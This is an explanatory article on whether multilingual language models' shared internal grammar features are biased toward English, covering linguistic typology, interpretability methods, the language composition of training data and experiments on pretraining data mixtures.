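# English bias in multilingual language models: how neutral are the representations they share across languages?

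## What would make a model's internal representations neutral between languages?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in many languages, so it can write, translate and answer questions in them. Some developers balance the training text across languages, as Cohere did with its Aya 23 models. Others train mostly on English text and find that the model can still handle other languages. Meta's Llama 3, for example, was trained on text that was over 90% English.

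Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found that both kinds of model reuse the same internal features for concepts like plural and past tense across many languages. A feature reused this way is a shared representation. It is language-neutral only if no one language's categories or habits have shaped it more than another's, so a plural feature that works in both Turkish and French could still be shaped mostly by one language. Brinkmann and colleagues think the shared concepts in a model like Llama 3 probably lean toward the way English handles them, though their experiments did not test this assumption. Checking for neutrality takes some linguistics, to know where other languages differ from English, and some knowledge of the model's internal structure, to know what a measurement can reveal.

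### How languages build words

Words consist of morphemes, the smallest pieces that carry meaning, and languages differ a lot in how they use them. An analytic language mostly uses words without prefixes or endings and expresses grammar through word order and separate small words. In the Mandarin question *Zhāngsān mà Lǐsì le ma*, "Did Zhangsan scold Lisi?", neither name has an ending, and only the word order shows who scolded whom.

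Turkish is agglutinative, which means that it chains suffixes with about one meaning each. *Ev-ler-imiz-den*, "from our houses", splits into *ev* "house", *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* "our" and *-den* "from". Removing the plural leaves the other pieces unchanged, giving *ev-imiz-den*, "from our house". Russian is fusional, which means that one ending combines several grammatical meanings. In *knig-u*, "book" as the object of a verb, the single vowel *-u* marks both accusative case and singular number. The dative is *knig-e* in the singular and *knig-am* in the plural, and the two endings share no part that marks the dative. Bickel and Nichols make the same point with the Russian genitive in *Exponence of Selected Inflectional Formatives*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures (an online database of grammatical features). They also found this kind of fusion to be unusual, since only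 8 of the 87 languages with case in their sample fuse the sampled case marker with number.

These types are matters of degree, and each label combines several properties. Haspelmath (1999), in *The Agglutination Hypothesis*, follows the linguist Edward Sapir in splitting the old scheme into three scales: how much a language packs into a word, how freely it joins stems, and how far its affixes fuse. Socolof, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Morphological Fusion Using Partial Information Decomposition*, go further and treat fusion as a measurable quantity.

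English has been classed as both fusional and analytic. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, group it with the fusional languages because one English form can carry tense, number and person together, but they warn that the types are gradient. Abeykoon, Weerathunga and colleagues (2026), in *Typologically-Informed Candidate Reranking for LLM-based Translation into Low-Resource Languages*, call English analytic in their table of language traits and fusional in their text. Both labels have some basis, since "painted" fuses a past tense onto the verb and "will paint" uses a separate word for the future. But English has very little inflection of any kind. Bickel and Nichols, in *Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb*, count how many grammatical categories a verb form can carry in 145 languages. Their entries give two or three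 for English and six or seven for Turkish, and 116 of the 145 languages sit in a higher band than English. Good results on fusional languages such as Russian and Greek therefore don't show that a model does well on languages resembling English, because Russian and Greek don't much resemble English in how much they inflect.

Four other differences will matter, and they cut across the three types.

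- Word order: English puts subject before verb before object, but Dryer, in *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, counts more languages with the verb last (564 of 1,376) than with the English order (488), and Russian allows all the orders while favouring the English one.
- Dropped pronouns: an English sentence needs its "I" or "she", whereas in Dryer's *Expression of Pronominal Subjects* only 82 of 711 languages normally have a pronoun in that slot, most of the others marking the subject on the verb and some, like Japanese, often not marking it at all.
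- Case: many languages mark a noun's role in the sentence by changing its form, although 100 of the 261 languages in Iggesen's *Number of Cases* never do.
- Grammatical gender: it sorts nouns by the agreement they trigger, so that in the Russian examples of Corbett, in *Number of Genders*, a magazine "lay" (*ležal*) on the table with one verb form and a book (*ležala*) with another, while English keeps gender only in pronouns.

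### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model's tokeniser cuts text into tokens, entries in a fixed vocabulary that need not match words or grammatical units. "Books" may stay whole, or split into "book" and "s", or, in an example from Arnett and Bergen, into "boo" and "ks". The model converts each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, the model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers.

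Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. A layer takes in the stream, computes something from it (including information from earlier positions in the text) and adds the result back:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + g_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $g_\ell$ is what that layer computes. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

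Researchers can study the inside of the model because layers add to the stream and don't replace it. Something that layer 5 wrote can therefore still be there at layer 20, as a direction in the same space. "The model has a plural feature" usually means that the vector moves in a particular direction in this space when the text is plural.

### Four tools and their blind spots

The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. One takes $h_\ell$ and puts it through the model's own output step:

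$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The result ranks the vocabulary by how close each token is to the intermediate vector. If a model is translating French into Chinese and the top tokens at layer 20 are English, the model seems to be going through English, and researchers have interpreted such results that way. The lens takes little compute and needs no training, but its output is limited to tokens, and it misses anything in the vector that the output matrix ignores. The vocabulary itself may favor English. A common English word is often one token while its Turkish counterpart is three, so a concept that belongs to no language could still appear as an English word because the vocabulary has no closer token. The lens also doesn't show that later layers use what it displays.

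Activation patching tests for causes. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The parents near the cars" and "The parent near the cars". They copy one internal state from the second run into the first and measure how far the model's preference shifts from "were" to "was". A large shift means the state carries information that the model uses for the choice. Across languages the same trick can move a state from a Turkish sentence into a French one. The exact version needs a fresh run of the model for every component, so Brinkmann and colleagues use an estimate, attribution patching, which multiplies the size of the swap by the slope of the measured outcome $m$:

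$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $a$ is the state being patched, with one value from the original ("clean") run and another from the run that supplies the replacement, and IE is the indirect effect. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every component at once, although the team uses a more accurate variant that takes more computation. A weakness of patching is that a whole state carries everything present at that position. Moving a Turkish state into a French sentence may move both "plural" and "this is Turkish", so we can't tell which one caused the effect.

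A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. Single dimensions of the stream are hard to interpret; one neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's vector $x$ from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

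The $v_i$ are the directions (the features), $f_i(x)$ is how strongly each is active, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the dictionary does not capture. People then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "plural noun".

A researcher who thinks in English categories will tend to find them when naming a dictionary's directions, and Brinkmann and colleagues caution that models may well divide up concepts differently from people. They trained their dictionary on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, then checked that it also reconstructed text in other languages well. That result is somewhat reassuring, but training mostly on English does little to make the dictionary learn a direction for a distinction that English lacks. Such a distinction could go unnoticed in $\varepsilon(x)$ even when average reconstruction is good. The method also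 misses anything that the model does not store as a straight direction.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the stream while the model runs, and the researcher observes the output. With an autoencoder feature, this means fixing its activation at some value $c$, which is equivalent to adding $(c - f_i(x))\,v_i$. If turning up a "plural" direction makes the model write plurals in both German and Turkish, the direction can cause plurals in both. This doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on it, because the researcher usually has to push the value well beyond anything seen in normal text, and pushing too far produces gibberish, such as one token repeated endlessly. Brinkmann and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a grammatical label from the internal vectors. They found that some features with a strong effect on a probe had no similar effect on what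 the model wrote, so recognising a plural and producing one may be partly separate skills.

### Shared, close to English, or English in its categories

With these tools, one can separate three claims that people often merge when they discuss "English bias". Sharing means that the same feature does the same job in several languages. Closeness to English means that the vectors in a model's middle layers are nearer to those for English text or English words than to those for other languages; studies of English-centred models have reported this. Having English categories means that the shared feature has the same category boundaries as English, even when the model is processing a language whose boundaries differ.

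Plural is a good test case because it looks universal but isn't. Haspelmath found in *Occurrence of Nominal Plurality* that 133 of 291 languages require plural marking on all nouns, as English does, though some of them drop it after a numeral. Another 28 have no plural nouns at all. In Shigatse Tibetan, *ri* means "mountain" or "mountains", and speakers leave the number open unless they add a numeral or a word like "many". In Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus, the plural is normally compulsory but impossible after a numeral, so people say the equivalent of "ten bird". Turkish also normally omits the plural after a numeral, as in *beş ev*, "five house".

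Suppose a model has one "plural" feature, active on English "houses" and on Turkish *evler*. The two languages share this feature, but at least three different features would fit that evidence, and they would respond differently to other phrases.

| Turkish phrase | English | If the feature tracks "more than one" | If it tracks Turkish plural marking | If it has English's boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
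| *evler* | houses | active | active | active |
| *beş ev* | five houses | active | inactive | active |
| *bir makas* | one pair of scissors | inactive | inactive | active |

The Turkish phrase *bir makas* ("a pair of scissors") is singular and refers to one object, so only English grammar gives any reason for a plural. A plural feature that is active on this phrase reflects English grammar. A feature that is active on *beş ev* ("five houses") but not on *bir makas* could be neutral, since it follows quantity. This test doesn't depend on where the vectors lie. The middle layers might produce English words under the logit lens while the plural feature follows quantity perfectly, or they might be equally far from every language while the feature is active every time a Turkish text mentions a pair of scissors.

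"Subject" raises the same problem. English groups the girl who sleeps with the boy who hits: both come before the verb, and both would be "she" or "he" rather than "her" or "him". Comrie's *Alignment of Case Marking of Full Noun Phrases* shows a different grouping in Hunzib, another language of the Caucasus. The word for girl, *kid*, has the same bare form when she sleeps and when a boy hits her, while the word for the boy who hits her gets a special ending (*oždi-l*). Of the 190 languages in Comrie's sample, 32 mark case this way. If a model has one "subject" feature that covers sleepers and hitters in every language, case endings alone can't show whether it has English categories or has found something that Hunzib also expresses by other means.

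Linguists often say that Japanese "drops" its pronouns, and in some theories a pronoun is there and then gets deleted. Dryer objects that since few languages require the pronoun, this risks "analysing other languages as being underlyingly like English". Training on English text may have built the same analysis into multilingual models.

### Four working tests of neutrality

The criteria below are working criteria for this question, not an established standard. A model can fail any of them for reasons unrelated to English bias, so the confounds matter as much as the tests.

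*Transfer is equally strong in both directions.* Train a probe for some concept on language A and let $T(A \to B)$ be its accuracy on language B, counted above chance. A model may simply represent some languages more crisply than others, so the fair quantity is the share of B's own ceiling that survives the move:

$$R(A \to B) = \frac{T(A \to B)}{T(B \to B)}$$

If a model's representations are neutral, $R(A \to B)$ and $R(B \to A)$ should be about equal. If probes trained on English did well in Turkish but probes trained on Turkish did badly in English, the model would probably be using English's directions for Turkish, along with some specific to Turkish. Researchers can make the same comparison with patching or steering instead of probes.

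In a neutral model, no language, including English, should be systematically nearer the centre than the others. To test this, researchers can average the vectors for the same content in each language, then measure how far each language's average lies from the average of all the rest. The result depends heavily on which languages are sampled. With ten European languages and two others, English will look central however the model works. A fair sample has to cover a range of language families and types.

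*Category boundaries follow each language.* This is the scissors test. It works only on items where the languages disagree, because any of the three plural features above would pass on an item where they agree, such as *evler*. Good material includes numerals, nouns whose gender differs between languages, and case, where Finnish has many more categories than German. I would give this test the most weight because it is the only one of the four that examines the categories directly.

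If a model's features are neutral between languages, they should stay the same when the mix of languages in its training data changes. If English shaped them, a model trained on less English should have different ones. The ideal comparison uses models that are identical except for the mix. Llama 3 and Aya 23, which Brinkmann and colleagues compared, also differ in their makers and training recipes, so a difference between their features would be hard to attribute to English. Features that stay the same could still be biased toward English. If much of the Turkish in a balanced corpus were machine-translated from English, for example, a model trained on it could have the same English slant as a model trained on more English.

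Perfect neutrality may also require more parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that sharing features between languages saves parameters but can cause bias where two languages use the same category differently, and that more language-specific features would reduce the bias but use more parameters. They don't know where the best balance lies. A model with an entirely separate set of features for each language would not apply English's categories to other languages, but it would not be neutral in the sense used here, which applies only to shared representations.

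## How much of the training data is English, and what does that do to other languages?

Few developers publish their training mixes in detail, which makes it harder to compare models with different mixes. The figure of over 90% English for Llama 3 comes from Brinkmann and colleagues, who apply it to many of the best multilingual models and cite Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

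### What the 90% counts

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. Roughly 50% were "general knowledge", 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The figure "over 90% English" is what remains after subtracting the 8%, so it counts code and mathematics as English. Those two make up 42% of the tokens, and a Python file contains English only in its keywords, comments and variable names. Without them, the ratio is 50 parts general knowledge to 8 parts multilingual, or about 86% English, assuming that all the general-knowledge text is English. If mathematics also counts as English, since much of it is probably English prose, the share is 75 parts in 83, or about 90%. Brinkmann and colleagues' point holds either way, but the choice matters when comparing Llama 3 with a model whose developers count code separately.

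A small percentage of a very large corpus is still a lot of text. Eight per cent of Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens were non-English, or about 1.25 trillion. That is roughly 70% of the size of Llama 2's entire training set, which had 1.8 trillion tokens.

Meta chose the 8% multilingual share of Llama 3's training data by experiment, weighing scores on English benchmarks against scores on multilingual ones. An automatic classifier sorted the web documents into 176 languages, and a second classifier, built on Llama 2, ranked the non-English ones for quality. Llama 2's own training data was about 90% English, so the quality rankings for other languages came from a mainly English model. Meta's report does not break down the 8% by language.

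Some older models are better documented. *All Languages Matter* (2023), a paper on how safely chatbots behave in different languages, reports that English made up 92.65% of the pretraining data for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 89.70% for Llama 2. French was second in GPT-3's data at 1.82%, while Russian had 0.19% and Hindi 0.01%. Russian had 0.13% in Llama 2's data, or about 2.3 billion tokens if the percentages refer to tokens. The same table gives 70% English for Google's PaLM 2, but that is a rough guess based on the earlier PaLM, whose data was 22% non-English, and on a higher, unspecified non-English share for PaLM 2. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives nearly 90% for Anthropic's Claude 2.

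### The web is less English than the models

Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that copies over two billion web pages about once a month and gives them away. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study in which at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. English was the main language of 40.58% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). Turkish had 1.35%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%.

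Common Crawl's published percentages cover only HTML pages and use only the first of up to three languages that an automatic detector finds in each (Common Crawl, 2024). A page from a Turkish shop with a lot of English product text could therefore be counted as either Turkish or English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) puts mixed-language pages in a separate category, which makes up a quarter of its Common Crawl sample. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* covers whole sites, so a ten-page site counts as much as one with a million pages. *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, covers pages on the million most visited sites and adjusts for multilingual sites.

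| English share | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | April 2026 | Pages on the million most visited sites, allowing for multilingual sites | OBDILCI |
| 35.9% | August 2026 | Common Crawl pages with English only | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |
| 40.6% | July 2026 | Common Crawl pages with English as the main language | Mortazavi and colleagues |
| 49.5% | August 2026 | Websites with English as their content language | W3Techs |
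| 60.9% | August 2026 | Common Crawl pages with any English (English-only plus bilingual) | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |

OBDILCI built its method to correct what it regards as a long-standing bias toward English, and its 22% estimate matches what its own model had forecast, so I would want an independent count before relying on it. The relevant figures for language models are Common Crawl's, because developers start from that crawl. None of the counts measures words or tokens.

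Even the highest of these figures is far below 90%. Yet GPT-3's training data was over 92% English, although more than 80% of its tokens came from filtered Common Crawl data. The web has changed between 2020 and 2026, but it's hard to see how a crawl anything like the current one could yield that share unless the filtering removed most of the other languages. Meta describes choosing the share of English for Llama 3. So developers' decisions account for a good deal of the tilt in English-centred models, adding to an imbalance already present on the web. Common Crawl thinks its own archive over-represents English too, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit addresses for crawling.

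*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026 had text that an AI had written or edited, against 17.0% of pages with no English. A developer who filters out such text would therefore lose a larger share of the English data than of the data in other languages.

### Who publishes a language mix

*What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models with downloadable weights, from 17 families, as it stood in late August 2026. It used 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard for AI developers. Of the 41 models, 37 met the criterion for data size, but only two met the one for language composition. Llama 2 was one of the two, but Llama 3.1, whose report has the single 8% figure, was not. At most one of the other models, which include Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 3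 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, met it. Models that didn't meet the full criterion may still have published a partial figure, as Meta did.

None of the 14 fully open models passed either, although their developers release training code and enough about the data for others to reconstruct it. This group includes OLMo 3 and Apertus, a Swiss model built for wide language coverage. Outsiders can count the languages in these models' data directly, which is more informative than a sentence in a report. Apertus 1.5 used about 17 trillion tokens, mainly from web documents in over 1,000 languages, but a corpus with that many languages could still be 95% English.

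The audit leaves out closed models, for which less information is public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data among the things companies are most opaque about. European law now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on an official template (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). AI Accountability Lab assessed 39 summaries and found 20 still missing, and no provider named the specific websites it crawls, although the template asks for them (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The models for which the lab could find no summary include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash (*GPAI Training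 Transparency*). OpenAI did publish one for its later GPT-6 Astra (*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

Nayeem and Rafiei's 2026 paper uses documented English shares of training data for three models, GPT-3, Llama 2 and Claude 2, none newer than 2023. Claims that today's best closed models are "90% English" may be right, but they usually extrapolate from these old figures.

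### Tokenisers and post-training data

The mix of languages in the training data also affects the vocabulary. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into one unit, many thousands of times. This produces an ordered list of merges in which common pairs come early, so a sample heavy in English favours English words.

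The order of a tokeniser's merges reflects the text it was trained on, so researchers can estimate the mix of that text from the merge list. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) does this for Meta's models. The Wikipedia portion of the first Llama's data covered 20 languages in the Latin or Cyrillic script, including Russian and Hungarian but not Turkish or Finnish, and Llama 2 reused the first Llama's tokeniser. For Llama 3, Meta took the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokeniser and added 27,744 of its own. The paper estimates that 48.5% of the text used to learn the added merges was non-English and 30.2% was code. Meta evidently wanted better coverage of other languages, but it extended an existing vocabulary instead of building one for them from scratch.

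Nayeem and Rafiei followed a bias through the whole pipeline for a case where it is unusually easy to isolate: American against British English. "Color" and "colour" have the same meaning and grammar, so a difference in how a model handles them can't come from the difficulty of the language. They compiled 1,813 such pairs and computed, for each pair and each collection of text, the American share of the occurrences:

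$$P_{\text{AmE}} = \frac{f_{\text{AmE}}}{f_{\text{AmE}} + f_{\text{BrE}}}$$

Here $f$ is how often each form occurs. American forms were in the majority in all six pretraining corpora examined. Their average share ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a corpus of books for spelling, and from 61% to 75% for vocabulary (such as "elevator" versus "lift"). A second method, which uses the frequencies of short word sequences in American and British books, gave American shares between 72% and 80%. It correctly identified 93% of 1,500 news passages as American or British.

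The study also examined post-training data, the smaller sets of example conversations and preference ratings used to turn a text predictor into an assistant. All 21 public datasets favoured American forms, which made up 76% of nearly 29 million occurrences overall and between 65% and 90% in each dataset. Tokenisers generally needed fewer tokens for the American forms. All ten models tested gave the British versions lower probability per token, even when both versions had the same number of tokens, so the tokeniser's vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. When asked for English without further instruction, models mostly wrote American English. Asking for British English shifted the output but didn't always remove the American default.

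The study covers two varieties of one language and has no baseline for how much of the world's English is American, so a share of three-quarters may simply reflect what people write online. It does show that a skew of about three to one in the data goes along with a consistent default in the finished model. In the July 2026 crawl, pages mainly in English outnumber Turkish ones by about 30 to 1. Spelling pairs can't show whether a larger imbalance between languages also affects grammar and meaning.

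Developers can correct some of the tilt toward English in post-training. *Multi-SFT* (2026) compares models tuned on multilingual instructions with models tuned on the original English versions of the same data. Seven of the nine models did better on multilingual benchmarks after multilingual tuning, and seven did better on English benchmarks after English tuning, mostly by modest margins. EuroLLM, a family of models with pretraining focused on European languages, gained most. Its three sizes beat their developers' own tuned versions by 0.6, 1.9 and 2.2 points on the multilingual average.

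### Changing the mix on purpose

Finished models differ in too many ways to show what the English share itself does. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained their own models instead, with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, on text in 30 languages. They changed the English proportion in steps and measured the loss on text held out from training:

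$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This is the average surprise per token, so a model that gives the actual next token $x_t$ a high probability has a low loss. Perplexity, another common measure, is $e^L$.

The experiment used two kinds of token budget. In one, the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, so each added English token replaced a non-English one. In the other, the non-English text was fixed at 90 billion tokens and English was added to it, for a total of up to 225 billion.

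| Budget | English (billion tokens) | Other languages (billion tokens) | English share | Loss in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixed | 40 | 60 | 40% | Roughly stable |
| Total fixed | 60 | 40 | 60% | Worse |
| Non-English fixed | 135 | 90 | 60% | Largely unaffected |

The two rows with 60% English have the same share and different outcomes. What separates them is how much text the other languages had. (The model with the larger budget also had more training overall, but if a high English share were harmful in itself, one would expect some sign of it there.)

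Foroutan and colleagues also tested the models on benchmarks. More English did not lower the scores of other languages, even when the total amount of training data was fixed. I wouldn't put much weight on that result, because the loss did get worse and benchmarks can easily miss a modest decline in models this small.

They describe the finding as more English "does not necessarily hurt", and also say that English benefits languages across families. The evidence that English is harmless is stronger than the evidence that it helps. Adding up to 135 billion English tokens to a constant amount of other text left the loss on other languages about the same. If English had taught the model a lot about those languages, their loss should have fallen. So the stable results with up to 40% English under a fixed total may mean only that a 1.1-billion-parameter model gains little from the last 40 billion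 tokens of non-English text.

The comparison with Russian supports a similar reading. The team trained models on two sets of languages, adding English, Russian, or both to each. One set was mostly Slavic but also included Mongolian. The other contained languages written in Cyrillic, including Kazakh and Kyrgyz, which are related to Turkish. English and Russian worked about equally well when they made up to 50% of the training data. From 60% upward, when the smaller languages had very little text of their own, Russian was slightly better. Combining English and Russian gave the lowest loss at every share.

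### Does a dominant language help?

Brinkmann and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why models trained mainly on English might do well in other languages. A model that learns one language thoroughly could acquire robust abstractions and extend them to others, whereas a model trained on balanced data could start with separate abstractions for each language and never merge them.

Schäfer and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 by duplicating English at the level of tokens, giving every token a twin with a different identity. This created an artificial second language with the same grammar and meanings as English but no shared vocabulary. Since the languages don't differ in anything else, any effect of the mix must come from their proportions. With little data, unequal proportions gave better performance in both languages than equal ones. The model also aligned the two languages better internally,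 and *Language Exposure Matters* (Hwang, Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports that the effect grew with model size and training time.

Using a clone of English keeps the experiment clean but limits what it can show. English categories fit the clone perfectly, so whatever the model learns from the dominant language is also correct for the other one. That would not hold for Turkish, which uses bare nouns after numerals where English uses plurals. The experiment shows that imbalance can help a model share what two languages have in common, but it cannot show the harm where they differ.

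Hwang and colleagues repeated the comparison with English, Dutch and Chinese. They trained tiny models of about 110 million parameters on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, adjusting the token budget for each language's byte premium (how many more bytes it needs than English for the same content). A balanced mix scored 46.23 on average across the three languages. The best English-dominant mix, with 80% English, scored 46.51, and the best Chinese-dominant mix scored 46.33. A mix with 60% Dutch scored highest, at 46.67. Differences under half a point from a single training run per setting are weak evidence that imbalance helps, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. The results also don't suggest that English is special, since the best mix was mostly Dutch.

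Neither team found any gain from training on English first. Foroutan and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model only English for the first quarter of training. By the end, its loss on other languages had converged with that of a model trained on all the languages from the start. Hwang and colleagues found staged training worse in all 15 comparisons. With 80% English, the Dutch score fell from 46.59 to 40.81 when the first stage used only English. So any advantage of a dominant language doesn't seem to come from learning it before the others.

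The largest set of measurements is that of Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, with 774 training experiments. For pairs of languages they asked how much a source language $s$ speeds up learning of a target language $t$. They trained one model on $t$ alone for 42 billion tokens ($d_{\text{mono}}$), noted its loss, and counted how many tokens a half-and-half bilingual model needed to reach the same loss ($\sigma_{\text{bi}}$):

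$$\text{score}(s \to t) = -\frac{\sigma_{\text{bi}} - 2d_{\text{mono}}}{d_{\text{mono}}}$$

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, the score is 0, because it has used the same 42 billion tokens of the target language as the monolingual model, and the source language has neither helped nor hurt. At 63 billion the score is +0.5, because text in the source language has replaced some of the target text. At 105 billion the score is −0.5, which is called interference.

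They filled in a 38-by-38 language matrix this way, measuring only 80 pairs directly and estimating the rest from other training signals (with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In the 30-by-30 part they plot, English is among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages, ahead of French with 16, Spanish with 13 and, more surprisingly, Hebrew with 11. A shared script matters most, and a shared language family also helps.

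A language can rank in the top five without a positive score. The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Urdu and Pashto had markedly negative scores with every language in the comparison. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian, do help each other. For a typical pair, though, a model trained half on another language needs more text in the target language than a model trained on the target alone to perform equally well. The scores are mostly symmetrical, so when A helps B, B usually helps A to a similar degree, though distant languages show more asymmetry. English seems to be an exception. It loses more efficiency in multilingual training than the other languages do, and Longpre and colleagues infer that it gains less from them than they gain from it.

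### Too much English and too little of everything else

Longpre and colleagues' formula for predicting loss makes it easier to see why a high English share and a shortage of other text are different problems:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_i \tau_i\,S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\,S(D_{\text{other}})$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, and $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The effective data $D_{\text{eff}}$ for a target language is the sum of its own text $D_t$, text in a few other important languages $D_i$, and all remaining text. Each source other than the target language is weighted by $\tau$, which measures how much it transfers. Giving those few languages separate weights raises the formula's $R^2$ on unseen language mixes from 0.66 to 0.82, so it matters which languages make up the rest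 of the corpus.

This formula doesn't include English's share of the training data. Under a fixed budget, adding English reduces the amount of Turkish text, $D_t$, and the loss on Turkish rises because a Turkish token lowers it more than an English token does. If English is added without removing any Turkish, $D_t$ stays the same and the extra English helps Turkish a little or not at all, which is the pattern in Foroutan and colleagues' two budgets.

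A shortage of text works through the function $S$. As long as a language has $U$ unique tokens and the model trains on no more than that, $S(D)$ is just $D$. After that the model is repeating itself, and the value of each further pass falls off:

$$S(D) = U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda(D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right] \quad \text{for } D > U$$

The effective data $S$ never exceeds $U(1 + 1/\lambda)$, however large $D$ becomes. A developer can raise a language's share from 0.1% to 10% by repeating its text a hundred times, but the effective data will still level off near that limit. In Longpre and colleagues' corpus, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as much text as English, and the curves for Hindi and Swahili bend as expected when text is repeated.

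When a language has plenty of text but the developer included little of it, the developer can give it a larger share of the training data or train for longer. When the text doesn't exist, reweighting achieves little, and the developer has to collect more text or rely on related languages with a high $\tau$. A third constraint is model capacity. Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages to a training mix worsens the loss in each, but less so in bigger models. Foroutan and colleagues found almost no such effect at 3 billion parameters. With English held at 40 billion tokens, going from 25 to 400 languages left the English loss at 2.678 when they sampled the languages in their natural proportions, and raised it from 2.675 to 2.707 when they boosted the rarer ones.

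A language's share of the web doesn't show whether it lacks raw text or only annotated data. Persian accounts for 0.70% of Common Crawl's pages, but Mortazavi and colleagues list a cleaned Persian corpus of 72.9 billion tokens, well over the 42 billion that Longpre and colleagues used as the target for a single language. Mortazavi and colleagues conclude that Persian has abundant raw text but lacks annotated data for particular tasks. Turkish has nearly twice Persian's share of pages, so if a mainly English model handles Turkish badly, a shortage of Turkish text is probably not the reason.

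All of these experiments measure loss or benchmark scores. A model could predict Turkish text well and still have a plural feature that activates on a single pair of scissors because the English word is plural. Rebalancing the training data across languages therefore doesn't necessarily remove English categories from the model's representations.

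## Do models use the same internal features for grammar in different languages?

A model could predict Turkish text well using either separate Turkish features or features it also uses for English. To find out which, Brinkmann and colleagues examined the features of the mainly English Llama-3-8B and the multilingual Aya-23-8B, using Aya's 23 languages, which include French, Russian, Turkish, Hebrew, Japanese and Vietnamese. They found features shared across languages, and later work on other models supports this for negation as well as agreement. The evidence for sharing is now fairly strong, but there is much less evidence on whether the shared features are neutral.

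### How far the languages overlap

Brinkmann and colleagues used Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences in which annotators have labelled the grammar of each word. For each concept labelled in at least six languages, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a separate probe in each language. Each probe's input was the sum of all the tokens' residual stream vectors after layer 16, halfway through the model. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used attribution patching to estimate how much each of its features affected a probe's score. A few features had most of the effect, so the team kept the 32 most influential for each concept and language.

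They then divided the number of features that languages have in common by the number on any of their lists. For two languages with lists $F_A$ and $F_B$:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A \cup F_B|}$$

The highest overlap was 50%, which for two languages means that they share about 21 of the 32 features. The dictionary has about 32,800 features, so two random lists of 32 would almost never share even one. A stricter comparison is the overlap between different concepts, which averaged 13.9% and rose to 40.6% for masculine gender and singular number. Many languages mark those two together on pronouns and adjectives. Some of the overlap between languages may therefore come from features that serve several concepts.

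Overlap was higher for concepts that more of the languages have, such as number. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. Most concepts had several features that mattered in nearly every language and many more that mattered in only a few.

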